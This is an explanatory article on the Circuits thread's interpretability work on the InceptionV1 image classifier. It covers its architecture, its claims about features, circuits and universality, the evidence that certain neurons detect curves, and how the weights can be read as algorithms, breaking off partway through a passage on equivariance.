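# The Circuits Thread on Vision Models (2020–2021) and Its Reception

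## What was the Circuits thread and what did it claim?

The Circuits thread is a series of nine articles about the inner workings of a single image classifier, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A team at OpenAI, with a few collaborators, published the series between March 2020 and April 2021 in Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. The team wanted to explain the classifier roughly as a programmer can explain a program, by identifying which quantities it computes between the pixels and the answer, and how it computes each one from the ones before.

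The Circuits thread belongs to interpretability, the part of machine learning research that tries to understand trained networks. According to a long-standing account of deep learning, the neurons in each layer combine features from the previous layer into more abstract ones, edges into shapes and shapes into objects. By 2020 some researchers doubted this account. On the thread's home page at Distill, the team proposed to test it by examining one network neuron by neuron and connection by connection.

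### What a convolutional network computes

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network converts this grid into other grids, layer after layer, using filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. In the first layer of InceptionV1, a filter covers a patch of 7 × 7 pixels in all three colours, so it has 147 weights. The network multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight, then adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get one number. It moves the filter along and repeats this with the same weights until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right gives large values wherever the image is brighter on the left than on the right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge.

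The first layer has 64 filters and therefore produces 64 channels. Later layers repeat the procedure with those channels in place of the three colours. Before handing a value on, the network applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. This step matters more than it seems to. Without some such nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions would amount to one big linear operation, and extra layers would add nothing. For channel $j$ at position $(x, y)$, the whole computation is

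$$a_j(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i \sum_{u,v} W_{u,v,i,j}\; a_i(x+u,\, y+v)\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is channel $i$ of the layer before, $b_j$ is the bias, and $u$ and $v$ run over the positions in the filter's window. The weights $W$ thus have four indices. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, point out what follows from this: fix the earlier channel $i$ and the later channel $j$, and what remains is a small flat grid, which one can simply draw. A positive entry means that activity in channel $i$ at that spot pushes channel $j$ up, a negative entry that it pushes channel $j$ down. Much of the thread consists of looking at such grids.

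The team used "neuron" to mean a whole channel. In the layer mixed3b, each filter produces a 28 × 28 grid of values, but all 784 count as one neuron because they come from the same weights. The team estimated that InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to work through. The articles refer to neurons by layer and number, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 in mixed3b.

The network learns its filters during training rather than having them written by hand. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network's answers come closer to the human labels on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The finished network classifies well, but training produces no explanation of what any neuron is for.

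### The architecture of InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet, the team's entry in that year's ImageNet competition, where it set a new state of the art. It has 22 layers with weights. The first three are ordinary convolutions with 64, 64 and 192 channels. The Circuits thread calls them conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine "Inception blocks" follow, named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b.

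Each block sends the same input through four parallel branches and stacks the resulting channels into one layer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the branches use different window sizes to extract information at different spatial scales. In the two blocks that matter most for the thread, the neurons are divided as follows.

| Branch | Steps | Neurons in mixed3a | Neurons in mixed3b |
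|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 1×1 convolution | 64 | 128 |
| 3×3 | 1×1 convolution, then 3×3 convolution | 128 | 192 |
| 5×5 | 1×1 convolution, then 5×5 convolution | 32 | 96 |
| Pooling | largest value in each 3×3 window, then 1×1 convolution | 32 | 64 |
| Total | | 256 | 480 |

A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at a single position and ignores neighbouring positions. It serves as a bottleneck before the larger filters, reducing the number of channels and therefore the computation. The 5×5 branch of mixed3a receives 192 channels. Connecting these directly to 32 neurons would take 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. Reducing the 192 channels to 16 first takes 15,872 weights in total, about a tenth as many.

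The bottleneck makes the weights hard to interpret, because each of its channels tends to carry a mix of information. Voss and colleagues get around this by multiplying the two successive sets of weights together and treating the product, which they call "expanded weights", as a direct connection from the wide layer before the bottleneck. This is an approximation, because it ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions.

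After the last block, the network averages each of its 1,024 channels over all positions. A final layer turns the averages into 1,000 scores, one per category, and a function called softmax converts these into probabilities.

### The authors and the articles

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had already used InceptionV1, the network chosen for the thread, to show how to synthesise an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, according to the contribution notes in the thread's opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Gabriel Goh then worked out the mechanisms behind several neurons, and Nick Cammarata extended the work to larger circuits and studied curve detectors in detail. Ludwig Schubert analysed another family of neurons, while Michael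 Petrov and Shan Carter built much of the software. Chelsea Voss joined for the later articles, and Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim contributed code.

The articles appeared in this order:

- 10 March 2020: In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues stated the three claims and gave short examples of each.
- 2020: The same six authors sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into groups.
- 2020: Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested at length whether one family of neurons in mixed3b really responds to curves.
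- 8 December 2020: Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described how networks learn rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies of one feature, with weights that rotate or flip to match.
- 27 January 2021: *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) covered neurons that respond where fine texture on one side meets a smooth area on the other.
- 30 January 2021: Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced how the network builds its curve detectors and rebuilt them with weights of their own.
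- 4 February 2021: *Visualizing Weights* collected the team's methods for drawing and interpreting weights.
- 5 April 2021: Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, reported that neurons of a similar kind gather in the same branch of a layer.
- 8 April 2021: Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, investigated the horizontal stripes that appear in the last convolutional layer's weights.

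The two April articles deal with patterns across whole layers. Petrov and colleagues wanted to work at this larger scale because they saw the small size of circuits as one of the approach's major limitations.

A "thread" was an experiment in publishing. It was meant to combine short articles, published at an earlier stage than a normal paper, with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields and an open discussion channel, which had more than 600 members by January 2021. The home page invited further contributions and promised more articles. Distill's volunteer editors announced a hiatus in 2021 and wrote about burnout. They allowed published threads to continue, but the last article listed on the home page is *Weight Banding*.

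### The three claims

Olah and colleagues worded their claims as follows:

1. Features: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions." The authors added that researchers can rigorously study and understand these features.
2. Circuits: "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." Here too they added that rigorous study and understanding are possible.
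3. Universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

A feature is a scalar function of the input, which assigns one number to each image or image patch. Many useless functions fit this definition, so the essay's glossary also defines a *meaningful* feature as one that responds to a property of the input that a person can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether networks contain many meaningful features.

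A direction is a linear combination of the neurons in one layer. If the layer's activations on some input are $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, then a direction is a list of coefficients $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$, and the corresponding feature has the value $v \cdot a = v_1 a_1 + \dots + v_n a_n$. Setting one coefficient to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a single neuron, and most of the features in the thread are single neurons. The thread uses the more general definition because some neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and a combination of neurons may then be the better thing to study.

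A circuit is a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are features, and its edges connect features in adjacent layers, each with the network's own weight for that connection. For two neurons in convolutional layers, that weight is one of the small grids described above. For two directions $u$ and $v$, it is $u W v^{\mathsf T}$, the sum of all the individual weights between the two layers, each scaled by the coefficients of the neurons at its ends. The circuits in the thread often have fewer than a dozen features. In one of them, window neurons excite a car detector in mixed4c from the upper part of its field of view, and wheel neurons excite it from the lower part.

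Universality is the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If it holds, other image classifiers should also contain curve detectors, built from earlier features in much the same way. Researchers could then hope for a "periodic table" of visual features that applies across models. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the project could survive without universality, but researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and start over whenever those changed.

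The Circuits thread cited precedents for its claims about features and universality, but its work on circuits had fewer. People had often visualised the weights of a network's first layer, which connect directly to colours and so need no interpretation, but Voss and colleagues knew of nobody outside the project who had read algorithms off the weights between hidden layers.

### Why the authors called the claims speculative

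Olah and colleagues described their claims as "deliberately speculative", and they explained what they meant with a comparison from biology. In 1839 Theodor Schwann put forward three claims about cells. He held that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things, and that it leads a double existence, as a distinct entity and as a building block of the organism. Both ideas survive in modern cell theory. Schwann also held that cells form freely, much as crystals do, and this turned out to be, in the essay's words, "horribly wrong". (The authors took this summary from biology textbooks and could not trace where the translation came from.)

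"Zoom In" argued that a strong statement of an idea can be worth making even if part of it later proves wrong. It presented its three claims, about features, circuits and universality, both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on how to study them. The advice could turn out to be good even where the empirical statements needed correction. The essay gave worked examples for features and circuits but called its evidence for universality anecdotal.

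Olah and colleagues also used the comparison to respond to a fear among some interpretability researchers that their peers found their work too qualitative to count as science. They pointed out that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, and that microscopes had been neglected for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through his. The example shows that qualitative observation can start a science, but it doesn't show that the Circuits work had done so.

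### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues thought that most interpretability research at the time looked for simple explanations of how an entire network behaves. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah set the goal of reverse engineering the network instead. Olah compared the network to a program in which every variable has lost its definition. The reader has to find out what each variable stands for, then how the program computes it. In a network, that means understanding the neurons first and then the weights.

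Interpretability researchers had no agreed way to tell whether such work had succeeded. Olah and colleagues compared their field to those that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as lacking a shared paradigm, where researchers disagree about what to study, which methods to use, and how to judge the results. Machine learning researchers tended to want a benchmark that scores interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction leaned towards trials with users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful, but a method can be useful to people without telling them anything true about the network.

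The essay proposed a third model, natural science, which treats a network as an object of empirical investigation, much like an organism. Researchers make falsifiable claims about it and test them. This is very hard for a whole network, because few interesting statements are robustly true of something so complicated, but it is feasible for a small circuit. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. In the talk, Olah said that when the team removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads with necks, the network began to misclassify animals that face right. If the network's answers had stayed the same, that would have been evidence against the team's account of the neuron.

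Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the model's behaviour. They expected that one could break the larger statements down into smaller ones "with sufficient effort", but in 2020 this was a hope. Statements about individual circuits are also much easier to falsify than the thread's three claims. For example, an experiment can refute the statement that neuron 3b:379 detects curves. It is harder to say what would refute the statement that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, because a neuron that nobody has explained might be meaningless or might still turn out to have an explanation.

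## What shows that a neuron detects curves?

The Circuits team wanted a test case for a dispute over what neurons detect, so it devoted an article to ten neurons in mixed3b that appear to detect curves. Researchers widely agreed that the first layer of an image classifier learns edge detectors, but they disagreed about reports of neurons for ears, cars or faces. Sceptics thought that these neurons responded to texture or that the evidence had been misread. Olah and colleagues thought the dispute was partly due to language, because people had no clear way to distinguish an object detector from a detector of some texture that nearly always comes with the object.

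Curves are more complex than edges but simpler than ears. A computer can easily draw as many as an experimenter needs, and the layer mixed3b is close enough to the input that one can trace every connection back to the pixels. Detecting curves is still hard. Programmers had tried for decades to write software that finds them in all kinds of photographs, with mixed success, and nobody trained InceptionV1 to do it.

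The team defined a curve detector as a neuron that responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, in one particular orientation. This excludes neurons that detect circles, spirals or S-shapes, even though those neurons make use of curves, and neurons that detect straight lines or sharp corners.

It is fairly easy to show that when one of the ten neurons fires strongly, there is a curve in the image. The team claimed four further things:

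- Causality: the neurons respond to the curve itself, and not to something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: they respond to curves of many radii, whatever the brightness, colour or texture.
- Purity: they have no second, unrelated function of any importance.
- Family: together, the ten neurons cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Four concern how the neurons respond to synthesised, photographed, drawn or rotated images, and the other three concern the weights. They meant the seven as a toolkit for checking any neuron, not only curve detectors.

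### Synthesising an image that excites the neuron

The first argument uses feature visualization, which turns training around. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. One starts from random noise, computes how the neuron's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps. If $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a_j$ the activation of neuron $j$ and $\eta$ a small step size, then

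$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x\, a_j(x_t)$$

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that neuroscientists also study cells by looking for the stimuli that excite them most.

In this bare form, the method produces fine, meaningless noise that excites the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees before each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Adding a learned model of what photographs look like would make the results more realistic, but nobody could then be sure whether a curve came from the neuron or from the added model.

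The method's main advantage is that it separates causes from correlates. In the 2020 talk, Olah illustrated this with neuron 4b:409, which fires for photographs of dogs' heads. From the photographs alone, one can't tell whether it detects heads, snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. The image synthesised for this neuron contained eyes, snout and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that it detects heads. For the curve detectors, the synthesised images are curves. Everything in these images is there because it made the neuron fire more, so they are good evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire.

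A single image may show only one of several things that excite a neuron, however. To guard against this, one can synthesise several images at once and penalise them for being alike:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_k a_j\big(x^{(k)}\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \neq l} \cos\big(G^{(k)}, G^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $G^{(k)}$ is a table that records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer fires together on image $k$. The cosine measures how similar two such tables are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For neuron 4e:55, this method produces images of cats, foxes and car bodies. For the curve detectors, it produced curves every time, which rules out a neuron that responds about equally to two kinds of stimulus.

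Feature visualization can't rule out that a neuron responds most strongly to curves but also weakly to something else. It finds the images that produce the strongest response, so a second kind of stimulus could weakly activate the neuron without ever appearing in an optimised image. Researchers later tested how far these images mislead people about a neuron's ordinary behaviour. Finding the weaker responses requires looking at ordinary photographs.

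### Photographs from the whole range of activations

For this second argument, the team studied a single neuron, 3b:379, because some of the work had to be done by hand. It fires in about 11% of cases across the dataset, and in the rest its value before the ReLU is negative. The team also examined these negative values to see how close the neuron was to firing when it didn't fire. The average was about −200.

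The team then drew images at random from each part of the range, and the pattern was orderly:

| Value of 3b:379 before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves: too flat, slightly off in orientation, or otherwise flawed |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, some curves about 45 degrees off |
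| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The bottom row is the most informative. If the neuron responded to smooth outlines in general, curves facing the wrong way should not be what inhibits it most strongly.

Photographs are ambiguous evidence because they contain many things at once. Many of the images that most excite 3b:379 are of clocks, for example, so the neuron could be detecting clocks rather than curves. To address this, the team used attribution, which means working out how much each earlier neuron contributed to the response. If the expanded weights are treated as direct connections, the neuron's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in mixed3a, so each activation times its weight is the contribution of one earlier neuron at one position. The team took the absolute values of these products, to include inhibition as well as excitation, and ran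 feature visualization on the result to picture the parts of the photograph that mattered to 3b:379. For the strongly exciting images, the pictures showed curves, such as the rim of a clock.

### More than 800 labels

Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. He sorted them into four groups: a curve in the right orientation across most of the image, an imperfect curve, a curve more than 45 degrees off, and no curve. An equal number of images came from each 100-unit band of activation.

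The labels separated fairly cleanly by activation, with curves highest and opposing curves lowest. But Cammarata had put quite a few images that excited the neuron in the "no curve" group. The attribution pictures for many of these showed faint curves that he had missed. After hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a subtle curve from an illusion. The team concluded that in such cases 3b:379 "is a superhuman curve detector".

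This may be right, but it is weaker evidence than the labels. The attribution picture shows only what the neuron's weights pick out. If those weights favour curved arrangements, the picture will tend to look curved even where the photograph has no real curve. One labeller, who was also an author, can't settle the matter. Having a second person label the disputed images from scratch would have helped.

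Cammarata sampled equally from every activation band, so strong activations, which are very rare in the dataset, were heavily over-represented. When the team weighted the labels by how often each level of activation occurs in the dataset, the strong responses became too rare to see on the chart, and most of the images labelled as curves were ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. At face value, this suggests that the neuron is a poor curve detector.

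An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 1,000 image patches produce the following activations:

| Activation | Patches | Labelled as curves | Total activation | Part due to curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| 5 | 16 | 12 | 80 | 60 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 80 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 43 | 250 | 149 |

By patch count, the neuron is a poor curve detector, since only 25 of the 110 patches that excite it are curves, and 27 of the 43 curves leave it silent or nearly so. But curves account for 149 out of a total activation of 250, or 60%. The four strongest patches are 0.4% of the sample and supply 32% of the activation passed to the next layer. The patch count is also sensitive to labelling errors. If the labeller wrongly saw a curve in 2% of the silent patches, that alone would produce all 18 curves in the first row.

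The second way of counting is what the team called contribution to expected value. The average activation is

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \int a\, p(a)\, da$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability density, so each level of activation contributes in proportion to $a\,p(a)$ rather than $p(a)$. The positive activations of 3b:379 follow an exponential distribution, and for such a distribution the two measures differ a great deal. If $s$ is the average over the cases where the neuron fires, a fraction $e^{-t/s}$ of those cases exceeds a level $t$, but they supply a fraction $(1 + t/s)\,e^{-t/s}$ of the activation. At three times the average, this comes to 5% of the cases and 20% of the activation.

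By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of 3b:379's output. The team considered this consistent with the neuron being a real curve detector and the remaining 45% coming from labelling errors and noisy images. It did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of how well a detector finds its target, because recall would have depended mostly on possible labelling mistakes among images that did not activate the neuron.

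Whether 55% is a good result depends on whether activation is a good measure of how much a response matters to the network. The team thought it was a reasonable estimate, and perhaps too cautious about the importance of strong responses, because weak ones often get lost where a network keeps only the largest value in a window, as InceptionV1 does right after mixed3b. Later evidence from another network points the other way. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of the classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in its accuracy and loss on every image. The 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31% overall, and for just 15% in the first group of layers after the initial convolution.

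They also found a neuron near the end of ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The purity claim denies that curve detectors have a hidden second function of this kind. The result doesn't transfer directly to 3b:379, because they ranked whole images by a channel's average over all positions, and a single sharp curve in a corner hardly changes that average. Still, it makes the unexplained 45% harder to dismiss. Olah and colleagues had argued that other stimuli must be rare or must excite the neurons only weakly, but accepted that their arguments did not fully exclude such cases.

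### Curves drawn to order

Clear curves are rare in ImageNet, and their orientation and radius are not measured. The team therefore drew its own curves, as neuroscientists had done when searching for curve-detecting cells, and recorded how each neuron responded as orientation and curvature varied. This third argument provides the best evidence for generality.

Simple drawings raised the neurons' activations as high as 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The drawings that activated them most had about the same orientation and curvature as the feature visualization. Filling in the shapes or changing their colours made little difference.

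On a chart with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other, the active region forms a triangle, because the neurons respond to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. A tight arc bends through many directions, so part of it is likely to match the orientation a neuron responds to. A shape can contain anything from no curve orientations, if it is a straight line, to all of them, if it is a full circle.

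The neurons do respond somewhat to straight edges, though, in a narrow band of orientations. This could be because an edge is a curve of infinite radius, or because the neurons accept any shape that points the right way. To check, the team drew angles, each made of two straight segments that meet at a corner. The neurons responded along two lines on the chart, one for each segment, where that segment ran along the preferred curve. They responded most where the two lines met, because there the whole angle looks most like the curve. The team then rounded off the corner step by step, and the peak response rose with every step. So the neurons do distinguish a curve from its straight parts, but only by responding more strongly to the curve.

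The triangles in the charts also have ragged, wispy edges, and a barely visible change in orientation or curvature can move the response by several standard deviations. The team called the curve detectors "fragile and non-robust" and reported the same problem in much simpler edge-like neurons as early as conv2d1. The charts vary only two properties of a drawing, and the team expected the neurons to be more fragile when any change to the pixels is allowed. The generality claim therefore holds for the broad pattern of responses but not for the fine detail, since two nearly identical curves can activate a neuron quite differently.

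Another limit of drawings, however carefully made, is that they cover only the shapes somebody thought to draw. The team couldn't render every possible shape, so it chose angles as a good test case. Such an experiment will not reveal a second function that nobody suspects. Random photographs are more likely to reveal one, so the two kinds of evidence partly make up for each other's faults.

### Ten neurons for 360 degrees

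The fourth argument, joint tuning, compares all ten curve detectors in the family. The team took photographs that excite one detector, rotated them, and recorded all ten neurons at each angle. Each neuron's tuning curve, the plot of its response against the angle, had a smooth bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next began. This is strong evidence that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. If 3b:379 were responding to some peculiarity of clocks, its neighbours would probably not start firing as the clock turned.

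The evidence that curve detectors cover *all* orientations is weaker. The team plotted the responses to drawn curves around a circle, with the angle showing orientation and the distance from the centre showing activation. In mixed3b this plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team partly explained the gaps by noting that the layer also contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations and help fill them. These detectors complicate the account, because the next layer can't determine from one such neuron alone which of its two preferred orientations is present.

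Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found detectors for several of the missing orientations in combinations of neurons. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, treated orientation as one continuous loop in the layer's activation space, which the neurons sample coarsely. On that view, some orientations appear to be missing because the loop is described one neuron at a time.

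The team also used these plots to compare layers. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. In the first two, they also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the team called echoes, but the echoes are gone in mixed3b. In mixed4a, the label "curve detector" becomes doubtful. Neuron 4a:406 is better described as detecting a tilted circle in three dimensions, because in photographs it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. The drawn curves measured its responses accurately but made it look like a detector of upward-facing curves with odd extra responses at two other angles. The team used this case to admit that such descriptions can be subjective.

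### Combing

In feature visualizations of curve detectors, short lines stick out from both sides of the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Nobody had predicted these lines, which slightly increase the neurons' activation. The team called this "combing" and found it in many models, including some trained to recognise places rather than ImageNet's categories. There is a hint of it in animals too. When researchers ran a similar procedure on a cell in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the images that excited the cell most was a round shape with lines sticking out.

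The team had several possible explanations and no favourite:

- Many important curves really do come with perpendicular lines, such as wheels with spokes or clocks with marks around the rim.
- The network may also use curve detectors to help find fur.
- Perpendicular lines may simply stand out more against the curve than a plain background does.
- Combing may be a by-product of how the network builds its detectors.

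A line detector has to reject repetitive texture, so it helps if parallel lines beside the main one reduce its response, but only up to a point. In conv2d1, perpendicular lines inhibit edge detectors. If a detector of perpendicular lines excites a later neuron, and parallel lines switch that detector off, the later neuron loses this excitation but is not inhibited further, because the ReLU keeps the detector's output from falling below zero. The inhibition would then have a built-in limit, and perpendicular lines would excite the neuron as a side effect. This would also explain why combing appears in line detectors and in practically every shape built from lines.

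Combing also caused a practical problem when the team used the curve neurons in a prototype that traces the curves in a photograph. The prototype drew unwanted perpendicular lines along the edges it was tracing. Combing is a minor problem for the argument about curves, because it means that "curve" doesn't fully describe what excites the neurons most. It doesn't suggest that they detect something other than curves. Olah and colleagues were honest to include the perpendicular lines in their description of the neurons, but this also shows how a description can be expanded to fit whatever results the experiments produce.

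### Arguments from the weights

The remaining three arguments leave the neuron's responses aside and ask how it fits into the network:

- Feature implementation (the fifth argument): the weights that lead into a curve detector can be read as a method for finding curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in them of a second cause of firing. This bears directly on purity, because it doesn't depend on which images somebody happened to test. But there are many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and a weak second function could sit there.
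- Feature use (the sixth): the neurons in the next layer that rely on curve detectors are those that one would expect to need curves, such as detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces. This is evidence that the network treats the signal as a curve. It can't show that the signal is free of anything else.
- Handwritten circuits (the seventh): *Curve Circuits* compares the team's rebuilt curve detectors with the natural ones on drawn curves and finds similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. This proves that the proposed method is sufficient to detect curves. A different method might produce the same responses, so it doesn't prove that InceptionV1 uses this one.

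These arguments depend partly on the first four. We can't say that a weight connects an early curve detector to a circle detector without knowing what both neurons detect, and the evidence for that comes mainly from feature visualizations and photographs, so an error there would carry over. The weights still provide a consistency check, because connections arranged in the shape of a curve would be surprising if the team had misnamed the neurons.

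The team expected to spend a week on the curve family, but the work took months. Few other neurons in InceptionV1 could be studied as closely. The team thought most didn't need it, because people can usually see a neuron's main function within seconds from a feature visualization and a set of photographs, and the team's first guess about curves had held up. But over those months the team also found things it had missed at first glance, including the sudden jumps in response and the large share of labelled curves that barely excite the neuron.

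## Can the weights of a vision model be read as an algorithm?

Three of the seven arguments about curve detectors rely on the network's weights, which the Circuits team thought a person could follow as a procedure. In this procedure, each neuron multiplies every input activation in its filter's window by a weight and adds the products before applying its ReLU. For a 5×5 filter over the 256 neurons of mixed3a, the sum has 6,400 terms. The arithmetic is easy, but a person can't interpret a weight of 0.3 from neuron 117 without knowing what that neuron detects.

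Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the weights to a program's instructions and feature visualizations to the names of its variables. A visualization can be misleading, as a variable name can. To check it, a researcher can examine the weights leading into the neuron, then the weights one layer further back, and so on to the pixels. Olah admitted that this is a lot of work.

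### Multiplying out the bottleneck

In InceptionV1, it takes an extra step to get weights worth examining. The curve detectors discussed here lie in a 5×5 branch, where a 1×1 convolution first squeezes the previous layer into a few bottleneck channels. Let $P$ be the weights into the bottleneck, $c$ its biases and $Q$ the weights out of it. The bottleneck channels $h_m$, and the value $z_j$ of neuron $j$ before its own ReLU, are then

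$$h_m(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c_m + \sum_i P_{i,m}\, a_i(x,y)\Big)$$

$$z_j(x,y) = b_j + \sum_m \sum_{u,v} Q_{u,v,m,j}\; h_m(x+u,\, y+v)$$

If one drops the ReLU from the first line, one can substitute it into the second and collect the terms. The number that then multiplies $a_i$ is the expanded weight:

$$\widetilde{W}_{u,v,i,j} = \sum_m P_{i,m}\, Q_{u,v,m,j}$$

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues usually got these numbers by taking gradients through the network after removing each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one.

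The shortcut is exact as long as every bottleneck channel is positive. Suppose the sum for one channel is −3 and its weight to neuron $j$ is −2. In the real network, the ReLU turns −3 into 0, so the channel contributes nothing. The expanded weights instead give it an excitatory contribution of +6.

Dropping a ReLU can also hide a connection completely. Voss and colleagues give the example of boundary detectors, which fire where fine texture meets a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. In a stripped-down version, let $L$ and $R$ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and on the right. Two neurons in the layer between compute the two differences, and the boundary detector adds them up:

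$$\mathrm{ReLU}(L-R) + \mathrm{ReLU}(R-L) = |L-R|$$

Without the ReLUs, the sum is $(L-R)+(R-L)=0$, so the expanded weights from texture to the boundary detector cancel out, even though texture on either side activates the detector. Voss and colleagues suggested looking instead at the largest gradient one neuron can have with respect to another, or at the gradient on particular images, but left this to a future article.

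In other cases, multiplying through makes the weights easier to understand. Neuron 3b:208 detects a black-and-white centre, and its strongest inputs in mixed3a are a few neurons that each detect black and white next to colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back, to conv2d2, shows that together these inputs simply check that the centre has no colour.

### From edges to curves

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors step by step from edges. Filters in the first layer detect edges in a particular orientation. The next layers combine these into rough lines, and then into cleaner lines and small "early curves". In mixed3b, the network combines lines and early curves into the full curve detectors. The weights follow much the same rule at every step. Positive weights lie along the shape that the later neuron detects, and they come from earlier neurons whose orientation matches the shape's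 direction at that point. Because lines feed directly into the curve detectors, it isn't surprising that a straight edge excites them a little.

Olah and colleagues looked most closely at how early curve detectors connect to full curve detectors. If two detectors have the same orientation, the 5×5 grid of weights between them contains a curve of positive weights surrounded by zeros or small negative numbers. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If its orientation is only slightly off, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where it fits better.

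A small example with invented numbers shows what this arrangement achieves. Let $A$ be the output of an early detector for arcs that bulge upwards, like an arch, and $B$ the output of one for arcs that bulge downwards, like a bowl. The later neuron should detect larger arches. It receives $A$ through the grid $K$ and $B$ through the same grid with the signs reversed:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&2&2&2&0\\ 2&0&0&0&2\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

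With a bias of zero, its value is the sum of $K \times (A-B)$ over the 25 positions. The early detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, the "echoes" that the team saw in the earlier layers. So let $A=1$ and $B=0.3$ at every point on an arch, and $A=0.3$ and $B=1$ at every point on a bowl.

- An arch that passes through all five positions with weight 2 scores 5 × 2 × 0.7 = 7.
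- A bowl whose bottom passes through the three middle positions has its ends in the top corners, where the weights are zero. It scores 3 × 2 × (−0.7) = −4.2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

Without the inhibition from $B$, the bowl would score 3 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.8, and the neuron would fire for the wrong curve. Inhibition probably also prevents this in InceptionV1, since the echoes are gone by mixed3b.

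The real weights are messier. For their clearest diagram of this circuit, Olah and colleagues picked four detectors 90 degrees apart that had clean weights and even spacing, and they said so. The general account does have some outside support. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar sequence in a vision transformer, a network with a very different design. Line detectors combine into a curve detector, which combines with further lines into a more complex one. This makes it less likely that the Circuits team imposed a story on InceptionV1's weights, although anyone who looks for this circuit now knows what to expect.

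### Equivariance

Turning the grid $K$ clockwise by 90 degrees gives

$$K' = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&2&0&0\\ 0&0&0&2&0\\ 0&0&0&2&0\\ 0&0&0&2&0\\ 0&0&2&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

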